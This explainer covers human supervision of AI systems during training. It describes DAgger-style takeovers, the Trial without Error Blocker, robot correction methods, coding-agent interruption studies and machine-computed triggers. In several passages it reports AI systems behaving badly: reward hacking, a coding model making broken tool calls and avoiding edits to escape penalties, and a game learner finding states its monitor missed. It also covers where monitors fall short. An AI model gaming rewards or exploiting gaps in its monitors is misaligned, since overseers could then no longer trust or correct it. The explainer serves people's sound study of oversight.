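# Human supervision of AI learning: when reviewers step in, what they sample, and how overrides work

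## What people supervise when a system is still learning

Human supervision of AI learning means watching, checking and correcting an AI system while training is still changing its behavior. The system may be a robot arm learning to stack plates, a driving program, or a language model learning to write software by attempting many thousands of tasks. Supervisors see only a small part of what the system does, and its behavior may have changed since they last checked.

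### The learning loop

A learning system chooses each action using a rule called its policy. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the cycle that most reinforcement learning methods share. The system observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, then observes the resulting state and receives a reward, a single number that scores how well it is doing. After one or more steps, the training software uses the record to adjust the policy, and the cycle repeats with a system that behaves slightly differently. The record of one run's inputs, actions and results is called a transcript, or a trajectory in robotics papers. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one moment.

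Methods differ mainly in where the teaching signal comes from. In reinforcement learning it is the reward, and nobody tells the system which action would have been right. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the goal as the largest expected sum of rewards over a run:

V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the state at each step, a is the action, R is the function that assigns the reward, and E is an average over the chance events in the policy and its surroundings. The choice of R matters a great deal because designers can usually write down only a stand-in for what they want, and training pushes the system towards that stand-in. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the stand-in while bypassing what the designers meant. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives roughly this definition.

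Imitation learning does not use a reward. An expert performs the task, the software stores pairs of states and expert actions, and training fits a policy that maps states to actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends it for behaviour that people can easily show but cannot program. It is weakest in states the expert never visited, because the learner has no expert actions to copy there.

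Training on human preferences sits somewhere between the two. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and its score then serves as the reward; Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe this learned stand-in for human preferences as the core of the method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model for this step. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

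P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the reward model scores two outputs equally, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 88%. The model then grades a vast number of outputs that no person has read, so a mistake in the original comparisons can affect many of those grades.

Developers often combine these methods. A robot may begin with demonstrations, practise with a reward and take corrections from a person along the way.

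### What human oversight means

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines human oversight as people monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, with the aim of sufficiently mitigating risks. A group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers agreed on this definition in the summer of 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. According to the paper, whether oversight works depends on the person having access to the relevant facts, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

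The words "typically while the system is running" suit a finished product better than a system that is still learning. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) goes further and describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. That is a good reason when each output stands alone, but when a system is learning, an output may also change the policy that produces later outputs. A reviewer who is too late to stop an output from taking effect may still be in time to stop it from changing the policy.

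*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the seminar, includes retraining and redesign among the possible interventions, alongside correcting an output or halting a process. It separates a real-time layer, where someone corrects single outputs, from a systemic layer, where developers look at behaviour in aggregate and change the system itself. When a system is still learning, the two layers overlap, because a correction to a single output can end up in the next round of training.

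### Why a learner is harder to supervise than a finished product

An audit of a finished product describes the model in use, but a system that is still learning can change after the audit. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose parameters change as users accept or reject its suggestions. The assistant sometimes refuses a request and the user, often a developer with a legitimate task, pushes back. If training favours user satisfaction, the assistant gradually refuses less, although nobody attacked it or decided that it should. Its makers' report on how well it refused harmful requests then describes an earlier version of the model.

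Monitors become outdated in the same way. A monitor is software that scores actions or transcripts and flags some of them for review, and its developers tune it on the current checkpoint. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, warn that such a monitor may later flag inputs that the system has since learned to handle, and miss kinds of failure that did not exist when the developers tuned it. They add that behaviour can change even while the parameters stay fixed, because a system may adapt within one conversation or through notes that it stores and rereads in later ones.

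These are arguments, and neither work measures how fast an audit loses its value. The Oxford piece also notes that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models. Their developers freeze the parameters before release and change them in separate, deliberate updates. But freezing fixes only the released version. The model still changes during training, and the gap between training and release can be short. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the responses of paying customers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. At that pace, a model is four or five versions old by the time a one-day safety review of it is finished.

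Training can make drift worse by reinforcing an error that nobody has noticed. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's language models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and the company traces the cause in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The pattern did not look alarming, and they left it alone.

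Some months and several models later, the habit was much stronger. A second investigation found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. The company then compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the nerdy style tended to score the versions with creature words higher. The habit also spread to responses where the reward had not applied. As mentions rose in samples with the nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. Some of the model's outputs then went into the training data for later models, and a search of the data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins.

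By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the new model had the habit even though the company had withdrawn the nerdy personality. This is OpenAI's account of its own error. The company inferred the spread from mention rates and the contents of training data, and it doesn't describe retraining a model without the reward to confirm the cause. Still, each step is plausible, and the timing is instructive because the symptom was easy to detect. It was a rare word that anyone can count with a text search. A habit of quietly skipping a safety check would be harder to find because there is no keyword to search for.

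At Cursor, training reinforced errors that mattered more to users. Composer has to call tools, such as a file reader, to edit code. The engineers at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by keeping those calls as negative examples. In another case, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that it was editing less often, and they changed the reward.

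When a system is still learning, what its supervisor does becomes training data. The tool-call failure, for example, began with a human decision about which records to keep. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) formalizes this for a setting in which a person watches a learning agent and takes control when its action goes against their wishes or leads towards danger. A function I(s, a) equals 1 if the person takes over when the agent chooses action a in state s, and 0 if they let it continue. A takeover can then enter the data as a preference, with the person's action ranked above the agent's in that state. A driver who nervously grabs the wheel too early protects nobody and teaches the car something false. Composer learns from customers who are trying to get their code to work, and a dissatisfied follow-up message counts as feedback whether or not the model was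 at fault.

A needless intervention in a system that is still learning can change what the system does when no one is watching, whereas in a finished product it only wastes a little time.

### When to look, what to look at, how to take control

Anyone who supervises a learner has to settle three matters, and they depend on one another.

The first is when to look. A trigger is a condition that prompts human attention or starts an intervention. Supervision is human-gated if the trigger is the unease of a supervisor (a person who can take control of the system or stop it), and machine-gated if the trigger is a score computed by software.

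In her talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted that monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples. In a large training run, only sampling is practical. Reviewers, who assess proposed actions or recorded transcripts, will read a tiny share of them, and whoever picks that share determines what the reviewers can find out. Selecting suspicious cases is a good way to catch failures but a poor way to estimate how common they are.

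How to take control is the last decision. An override is any human act that blocks, replaces, stops or reverses what the system does. Which overrides remain available depends on how early someone looked, and there are five points at which a person can act:

1. Before an action. A reviewer approves or blocks what the system proposes, say the deletion of a database. No harm has occurred yet, but the system has to wait for an answer.
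2. During an action. A supervisor takes the wheel or presses the stop button, often with only seconds to decide.
3. After an action. A reviewer reads the transcript, and people repair what they can.
4. Before an update. Engineers drop the transcript from the training data, relabel it or change the reward. The harm outside stays done, but the policy does not learn from it.
5. Before release. The team tests the new checkpoint and, if the results are bad, keeps the old one in service.

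The fourth point is specific to systems that learn, and it seems to give reviewers more time because a stored transcript, unlike a moving car, can wait for a careful reader. How long it can wait depends on the training schedule. In Cursor's loop, collecting data, updating the model and testing the new checkpoint take about five hours in total, and each cycle takes in billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, which is more than a team can read. People therefore supervise mostly by designing the reward and the tests, and by investigating unusual measurements.

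### Misses, false alarms and an invented example

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which someone has to pick out the cases that matter from a stream of cases that mostly don't. The monitor can fail to flag a harmful case (a miss) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm).

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. People often confuse precision with the catch rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The two have different denominators and can differ widely when prevalence is low.

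In an invented example, a training run yields 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 2,500 are harmful. A monitor flags 10,000 transcripts, and 2,000 of these are harmful. The other 500 harmful transcripts are among the 990,000 it did not flag. The available experts can read 1,000 transcripts.

- Prevalence is 2,500 / 1,000,000 = 0.25%.
- The monitor's catch rate is 2,000 / 2,500 = 80%.
- Its precision is 2,000 / 10,000 = 20%.

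The monitor finds four in five of the harmful transcripts, but four in five of its flags are false alarms. Harmless transcripts are so plentiful that even a small error rate on them fills the flagged pile. A reviewer who works through that pile will spend most of the day reading harmless transcripts and may become careless. If the reviewer instead reads at random from the whole run, nearly all of the transcripts will be harmless.

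The experts' 1,000 readings cannot cover all 10,000 flagged transcripts. If they read only flagged transcripts, they will find plenty of harm but learn nothing about the 500 misses, which may include a kind of failure that the monitor cannot detect at all. If they read some unflagged transcripts instead, they give up almost certain finds for a chance to learn what the monitor misses. In a real run, nobody would know the figures 2,500 and 500. The team would see 10,000 flagged transcripts and a much larger number of unflagged ones, and would have to estimate the rest from fallible reviewers' reports while the next update was already changing the policy.

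## People who watch the learner and step in

A person can supervise a learner the way a driving instructor does, by watching it and taking the controls when it goes wrong. Robotics researchers adopted this approach partly because a learner trained by imitation has no example to copy in states the expert never visited.

### Why mistakes multiply

When a policy that has only ever copied an expert makes a small mistake, it lands somewhere unfamiliar, and a second mistake becomes more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the chance that the policy departs from the expert's choice in the kind of state the expert visits. J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

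J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

T appears squared because a mistake can come at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, spoil every step after it. In a run of 100 steps with an error rate of one in 1,000, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes did not spread, but the bound allows an extra cost of up to 10.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches by itself:

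1. The expert performs the task, and the software fits a first policy to the record.
2. That policy performs the task. For each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action that would have been right.
3. The software adds the new pairs of states and actions to all the earlier ones, fits a new policy to the whole set, and returns to step 2.

With enough rounds, the best policy in the series satisfies a different bound:

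J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve over all the states visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. DAgger teaches the learner to recover from mistakes, so it helps most in tasks where recovery is possible. If an expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. But u may be as large as T when one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, and DAgger then loses its advantage over plain copying.

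Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A policy that copied a human player's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 steering examples per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert had never been in.

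### Letting the person choose the moment

In the later rounds of the kart experiment, the learner steered alone, and the expert's steering was recorded as data without moving the kart. People steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger*, and they steer worse when it doesn't respond to them. DAgger also has a mixed version, in which software tosses a weighted coin at every step to decide whether the person's action or the learner's takes effect. This can feel like lag in the controls, and drivers who sense lag tend to overcorrect. On a real road, it is also unsafe to let a half-trained policy drive the car.

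HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) leaves the switch to the person. Kelly and colleagues write the rule as

action = g(x) × (person's action) + (1 − g(x)) × (learner's action)

where g(x) is 1 if the supervisor judges the state x unsafe and 0 otherwise. The learner drives until the supervisor takes over. The supervisor then has sole control, brings the car back to a safe position, and hands over again. The software records the person's actions only during these recoveries and adds them to the training data for the next policy.

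In the test, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from the same policy, which had been trained to copy 10,000 human actions, and then received about 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds. The real-world version used a real car with simulated obstacles, and a safety driver sat in it throughout. A second driver, who could see the obstacles, took control by turning a steering wheel and handed control back by pressing a button. Over five obstacle layouts, the policy trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the policy trained only by copying had one collision and six departures. Judging by the published rates, each of these two policies drove about a kilometre. Kelly and colleagues say this is too little driving for firm conclusions. The learning curves from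 their simulator are consistent with these results and are better evidence.

Takeovers also show when people become uneasy. Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks side by side and measured the learner's uncertainty by how much their outputs differed. They recorded this uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the records to get a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often when it started in states above the threshold as in states below it. Software can use such a score to call in a person, but in this study the person still decided when to take over.

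HG-DAgger depends on the supervisor seeing danger in time. In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues rule the method out for settings where an expert cannot quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation. If the supervisor overlooks a danger, there is no takeover and therefore no training example. Takeovers also yield fewer examples as the learner improves. In the last round of the driving test, HG-DAgger collected fewer than the planned 2,000 actions because the policy was by then avoiding the unsafe states without help.

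### Trial without Error

A year earlier, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had tried to remove the need for a person to keep watching the learner. They worked with reinforcement learning, where safety is harder because a system that learns by trial and error normally has to do something terrible, or something very like it, before it can learn not to. They asked whether a learner could master a task without a single catastrophe, which they defined as an action that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training.

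The scheme has three phases. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down video game. When the learner proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it and sends a safe one to the game, and the learner receives a penalty. The software stores every state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. The game then pauses while the researchers train a neural network, the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions. They set its threshold low enough to miss no catastrophes in the data, which causes some false alarms. Finally, the Blocker takes over from the person, and the learner trains at full game speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

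Two of the researchers watched the learner play three Atari games. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it was shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. They chose only catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment without any skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier.

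In Pong and Space Invaders, learners trained under the scheme played well and caused no catastrophes, while learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker still worked with a different learner that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Oversight could never stop, though, because the Pong learner still attempted the forbidden move about once in 100 episodes long after it had mastered the game. When the researchers switched off further learning, the rate fell to three in 1,000. When they also removed the randomness from its choices, the rate fell to zero. With learning on, the probability that the policy gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The learner was forgetting what to avoid, because a well-guarded system gets little experience of the actions it must avoid. An audit would have passed the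 policy if it took place when that probability was low.

Oversight worked less well in Road Runner, where the player is a bird that runs from a coyote. Learners had already found that they could repeat the first level by dying at exactly the right moment. Points are easier to get there than on the second level. The first Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths stayed rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the learner found another version, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level of a learner with no oversight.

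Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames that had trained the Blocker, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 with no oversight. A twentyfold drop after 20 minutes' work suggests that a few careless labels had caused much of the harm. But 0.0001 is still one death in every 10,000 frames, or 1,600 over another 16 million. The learner was in effect searching for fatal actions the Blocker would miss, and it had far more time to search than anyone had spent labelling.

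### What the watching costs

The same work contains a formula for the overseer's time that has aged better than the games. The total time C is the time per judgement multiplied by the number of judgements:

C = t × N_all

The Blocker cannot learn from safe examples alone. It needs some number of catastrophic ones, N_cat, and the overseer has to sit through all the safe observations that come between them. If ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and

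C = t × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The beginner in that experiment kept blundering towards the forbidden zone, which kept ρ small. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the researchers started with a learner that was already that careful, the same 120 examples would have cost

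0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 111 days

That is 111 days around the clock, or 333 eight-hour working days, for a rule as simple as keeping a paddle off the bottom of a screen.

The safer the learner, the more human time it takes to train its overseer. Saunders and colleagues assume a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed the second case takes two weeks of round-the-clock work. Examples are easier to collect early, when the learner is clumsy and catastrophes are frequent, but they don't cover everything the learner does later, when the overseer most needs to be right. The death in the top right-hand corner, for example, appeared only after 16 million frames.

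The formula also applies to reviewing a language model's transcripts. In the invented training run described earlier, one transcript in 400 was harmful. A reviewer who read transcripts at random, taking five minutes for each, would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to find 120 harmful ones. Saunders and colleagues suggest ways to lower ρ, such as having the learner deliberately seek out catastrophes, or having software call the person only when the learner nears a dangerous or unfamiliar state. They add that the software in the second approach must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is a hard condition to meet.

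### Robots that learn from corrections today

Current robot learning avoids part of this burden by starting with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model may handle most of a task but fail in the last few millimetres, for example when a plug has to enter a socket. People take over mostly to help the robot through that part, and less to prevent catastrophes.

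In *BEE* (2026), Zhao, Yan and colleagues, most of them at the robot maker AgiBot, keep the pretrained model fixed and train a small second policy that adjusts its proposals. When the operator takes over, the software stores both the proposed movement and the human one. From these pairs another network learns to predict how a person would correct a given proposal, and how consistent such corrections are for each joint of the arm. Training then penalises departures from the predicted correction according to

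ρ = (1/D) × Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ²

This ρ is unrelated to the one in the cost formula. D is the number of dimensions of the movement, aᵢ is the robot's action in dimension i, hᵢ is the predicted human correction and σᵢ is the predicted spread of human corrections in that dimension. In the phone-charging task, the spread was about three times as large in the most variable joint as in the steadiest one. The formula squares the spread, so the same deviation counts roughly nine times as much in the steadiest joint. The robot therefore has to follow the human correction closely where corrections are consistent, but may look for a better action where they vary.

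Zhao and colleagues compared this with RL Token, another 2026 method that trains a small policy on top of a fixed model but replaces the proposal with the human's action in the training data. Both methods started with about 20 recorded episodes of corrections and had the same amount of further practice. The last two columns of the table give the share of control steps during training in which the operator was driving.

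| Task | Success before training | Success, RL Token | Success, BEE | Human control, RL Token | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85.3% | 65.3% |

Each success rate comes from 60 trials, and for the charger and the cloth it covers only the delicate final phase. RL Token did reach about 97% on the charger, with roughly three times as much practice. Zhao and colleagues also ran HIL-SERL and SiLRI, two methods from 2025, on some of the tasks. In HIL-SERL, people take over in states where the robot tends to fail. SiLRI varies, from state to state, how strongly the robot imitates people. Neither came close with the same amount of data.

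These results are encouraging about how much a robot can learn from a few dozen corrections, but less so about how much human labour it takes. Even with the better method, a person controlled the robot for between an eighth and two thirds of all control steps, on tasks that last 30 to 60 seconds. That share also depends on when the individual operator loses patience, and Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators for future work.

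### How programmers interrupt coding agents

Far more people now supervise coding agents than robots. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a programmer's project. The evidence on how programmers supervise these agents comes from deployed agents, not from systems in training, but programmers, like robot operators, have to decide when to step in.

The largest body of data is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes usage records from the company's agent Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can skip that step by turning on auto-approve. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.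 A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. That would be a move from checking before each action to the human-gated supervision of HG-DAgger. This is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. The users in the sample had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was a very heavy user and may have worked differently from the start. A count of interruptions also does not measure how many harmful actions went through without one.

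In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Dangerous actions were not among the five most common reasons. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the product and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the growth of auto-approve suggests that many users would rather switch off approval prompts than keep answering them.

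Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. In the survey, conducted in August and September 2026, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond what the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, or developers may fail to notice them, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

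There is some reason to suspect the latter. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The seven types included reading passwords, running destructive commands and changing production systems. The rate was 61% among people who carefully read most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference well within chance. It was higher among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%). This association remained after an adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained it because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of changes to the code, were less likely to approve four of the riskier action types without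 close review.

These findings are all self-reported, and approving a familiar command without studying it can be sensible. Still, developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to look less closely at the requests they received, and they did not make up for it with other safeguards. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what the agent had done. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may be shifting their attention from approving to watching, which would fit Anthropic's records, but they leave this as an untested hypothesis.

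If these agents learned from their users, as Cursor's Composer already does, auto-approved commands would enter the training data as actions the person had let continue. Nothing in the data would distinguish them from commands a programmer had read and considered.

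## Triggers computed by the machine: novelty, risk and disagreement

HG-DAgger works only while somebody is watching, so one person cannot use it to supervise a warehouse full of robots. Machine-gated supervision lets the supervisor do other work until a score crosses a threshold. But the supervisor does not see what the learner does between calls, so the choice of what the score measures matters a great deal.

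### Predicted disagreement

One option is to predict whether the supervisor would have acted differently. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, pair the driving policy with a second network, which they call the safety policy. Their method, SafeDAgger, starts from a simple measure:

deviation = (learner's steering angle − supervisor's steering angle)²

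A state counts as unsafe if the deviation exceeds a threshold τ. The software can check this for any state where it has a record of the supervisor's action. The safety policy learns to predict the result from the camera image alone, so on the road it can judge a new state without the supervisor's action. If it predicts a large deviation, the supervisor drives, and the software adds those states to the training data. The software retrains both networks after every round, because the states that the learner handles badly change as it improves.

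Zhang and Cho argue that predicting the driver's errors can be much easier than avoiding them, because the safety policy might only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one. They tested the method in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the supervisor. SafeDAgger queried the program far less often than DAgger did, and its car drove more laps without a crash.

In practice SafeDAgger tends to switch back and forth. The safety policy also decides when the supervisor may let go, so one optimistic prediction returns control after a step or two, and the next prediction takes it away again. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, count what this costs the supervisor:

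B = L × C + D

C is the number of times control changes hands, in either direction, D is the number of actions the supervisor performs, and L is the time one change takes, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each take 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each take 4L + 20. If the supervisor has to walk over to the robot, and the walk takes the time of 30 actions (L = 30), the totals are 620 and 140 for the same amount of teaching.

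LazyDAgger changes the rule for returning control. While the supervisor is acting, the software compares the supervisor's actual action with the one the learner would have taken, so it doesn't need a prediction. The difference must also fall below a stricter threshold than the one that triggered the intervention. This prevents frequent switching, just as a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 keeps the boiler from starting every minute. LazyDAgger also adds slight random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the recorded corrections cover more states.

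On three simulated movement tasks, again with a program as supervisor, LazyDAgger switched control between the learner and the supervisor 60% less often than SafeDAgger. It achieved the same reduction on a real robot arm handling fabric, with a higher success rate. But its interventions were longer, and in a simulated fabric task it needed more supervisor actions in total than SafeDAgger.

### Disagreement among copies of the learner

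Another signal, which needs no model of the supervisor, is the disagreement among several networks trained side by side. Kelly and colleagues recorded this disagreement at takeovers. The networks tend to agree in familiar states and disagree in unfamiliar ones, where the data doesn't constrain their outputs. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) use the disagreement as a measure of doubt to decide whether the learner may act. They report better safety and faster learning than other DAgger variants on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run.

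*CubeDAgger* (2025), a later method that builds on this one, writes out the rule. With K networks that propose actions a₁ to a_K, whose average is ā, the spread is

σ = √( (1/K) × Σ (aₖ − ā)² )

The learner acts only if the spread σ is below one threshold and the distance between ā and the supervisor's action is below another. The second condition requires the supervisor to supply an action at every step, so only the first can be checked while the supervisor is busy elsewhere.

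Neither signal measures how much an error would matter. A robot that feeds a patient may have brought the spoon to the mouth hundreds of times, so the state is familiar and the networks agree, yet a slip of a centimetre matters more there than anywhere else on the route. When a robot and its supervisor disagree, two very different paths through empty air may both be fine, but a tiny difference at the moment of grasping can lose the object. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) make both objections in *ThriftyDAgger* and add a direct estimate of the chance of failure.

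### ThriftyDAgger in full

The algorithm computes two scores for each state. Novelty is the variance of the proposed actions across five networks, averaged over the dimensions of the movement. Each network learns from its own random resample of the supervisor's data. Risk is

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q estimates the probability that the robot will reach the goal if it takes action a in state s and carries on by itself, with a slight discount for goals that lie further off. Another network learns Q from recorded steps. Its target is 1 for a goal state and, for any other state, slightly less than its own estimate for the next state, so that success and failure at the end of a run gradually change the estimates for earlier steps.

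Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The supervisor demonstrates the task, and the software fits the five networks and the first risk estimate.
2. The robot starts each episode in control. The software calls the supervisor if novelty exceeds δ_h or risk exceeds β_h.
3. The supervisor drives, and the software stores the supervisor's actions as training data.
4. The robot gets control back only if the squared difference between its action and the supervisor's is below δ_r and risk is below β_r, which is lower than β_h.
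5. After the episode, the software retrains the policy and the risk estimate, recomputes the thresholds, and returns to step 2.

Either novelty or risk is enough to call the supervisor, but the robot must pass both tests to resume. A novel state triggers a call even when the risk score is low, because the risk estimate should not be trusted in states unlike those in its training data.

People set a budget α, the share of steps at which they are willing to be called. The software then computes the thresholds, setting δ_h and β_h at the (1 − α) quantile of the novelty and risk scores in states the robot has already visited. The thresholds for returning control to the robot are β_r, the median of past risk scores, and δ_r, the average squared difference in the states where the supervisor was in control.

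Suppose the robot has to thread a ring over a peg and, for simplicity, moves only sideways. It has visited 2,000 states and α is 0.01, so each alarm threshold is set so that 20 past states score above it, say 3.0 for novelty and 0.60 for risk. The median risk is 0.25 and the average squared difference is 4.0. In free air the five networks propose moves of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 mm. The mean is 2 and the variance is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.4, well below the novelty threshold of 3.0.

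| Moment | Novelty | Risk | Squared difference | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring travels through free air | 0.4 | 0.15 | not available | Robot |
| Ring catches on the side of the peg | 0.4 | 0.72 | not available | Supervisor |
| Supervisor pulls the ring back | not used | 0.55 | 9 | Supervisor |
| Ring is over the peg but tilted | not used | 0.40 | 1 | Supervisor |
| Ring is level and centred | not used | 0.20 | 1 | Robot |

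A trigger based on novelty alone would have missed the jam. If the robot had used the same risk threshold to hand over control and to take it back, it would have taken over again while the ring was still tilted.

The budget limits how often the robot calls for help, but it doesn't measure safety. The thresholds are set so that about 1% of past states lie above each one, however well or badly the robot performs. Each of the two triggers gets the full budget, so together they can use up to 2α. In the peg experiment α was 1%, and the switching rates were 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk.

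### What the experiments found

That experiment used a simulated arm with a person at the keyboard. All the interactive methods started from 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps. Hoque and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger with each of its two signals removed in turn. The last column below shows the supervisor's share of those 10,000 steps, calculated from the paper's totals.

| Method | Success alone (of 100) | Success with supervisor on call (of 20) | Interventions in training | Steps driven by supervisor |
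|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 334 | 15% |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 82 | 10% |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 124 | 17% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 60 | 26% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 87 | 9% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 84 | 42% |

A policy that only copied demonstrations succeeded 24 times in 100, even with 50% more demonstrations to learn from. ThriftyDAgger did best, ahead even of HG-DAgger, in which a person who knew the task chose when to intervene. Hoque and colleagues conclude that their triggers lead to corrections at least as informative as those a person would choose.

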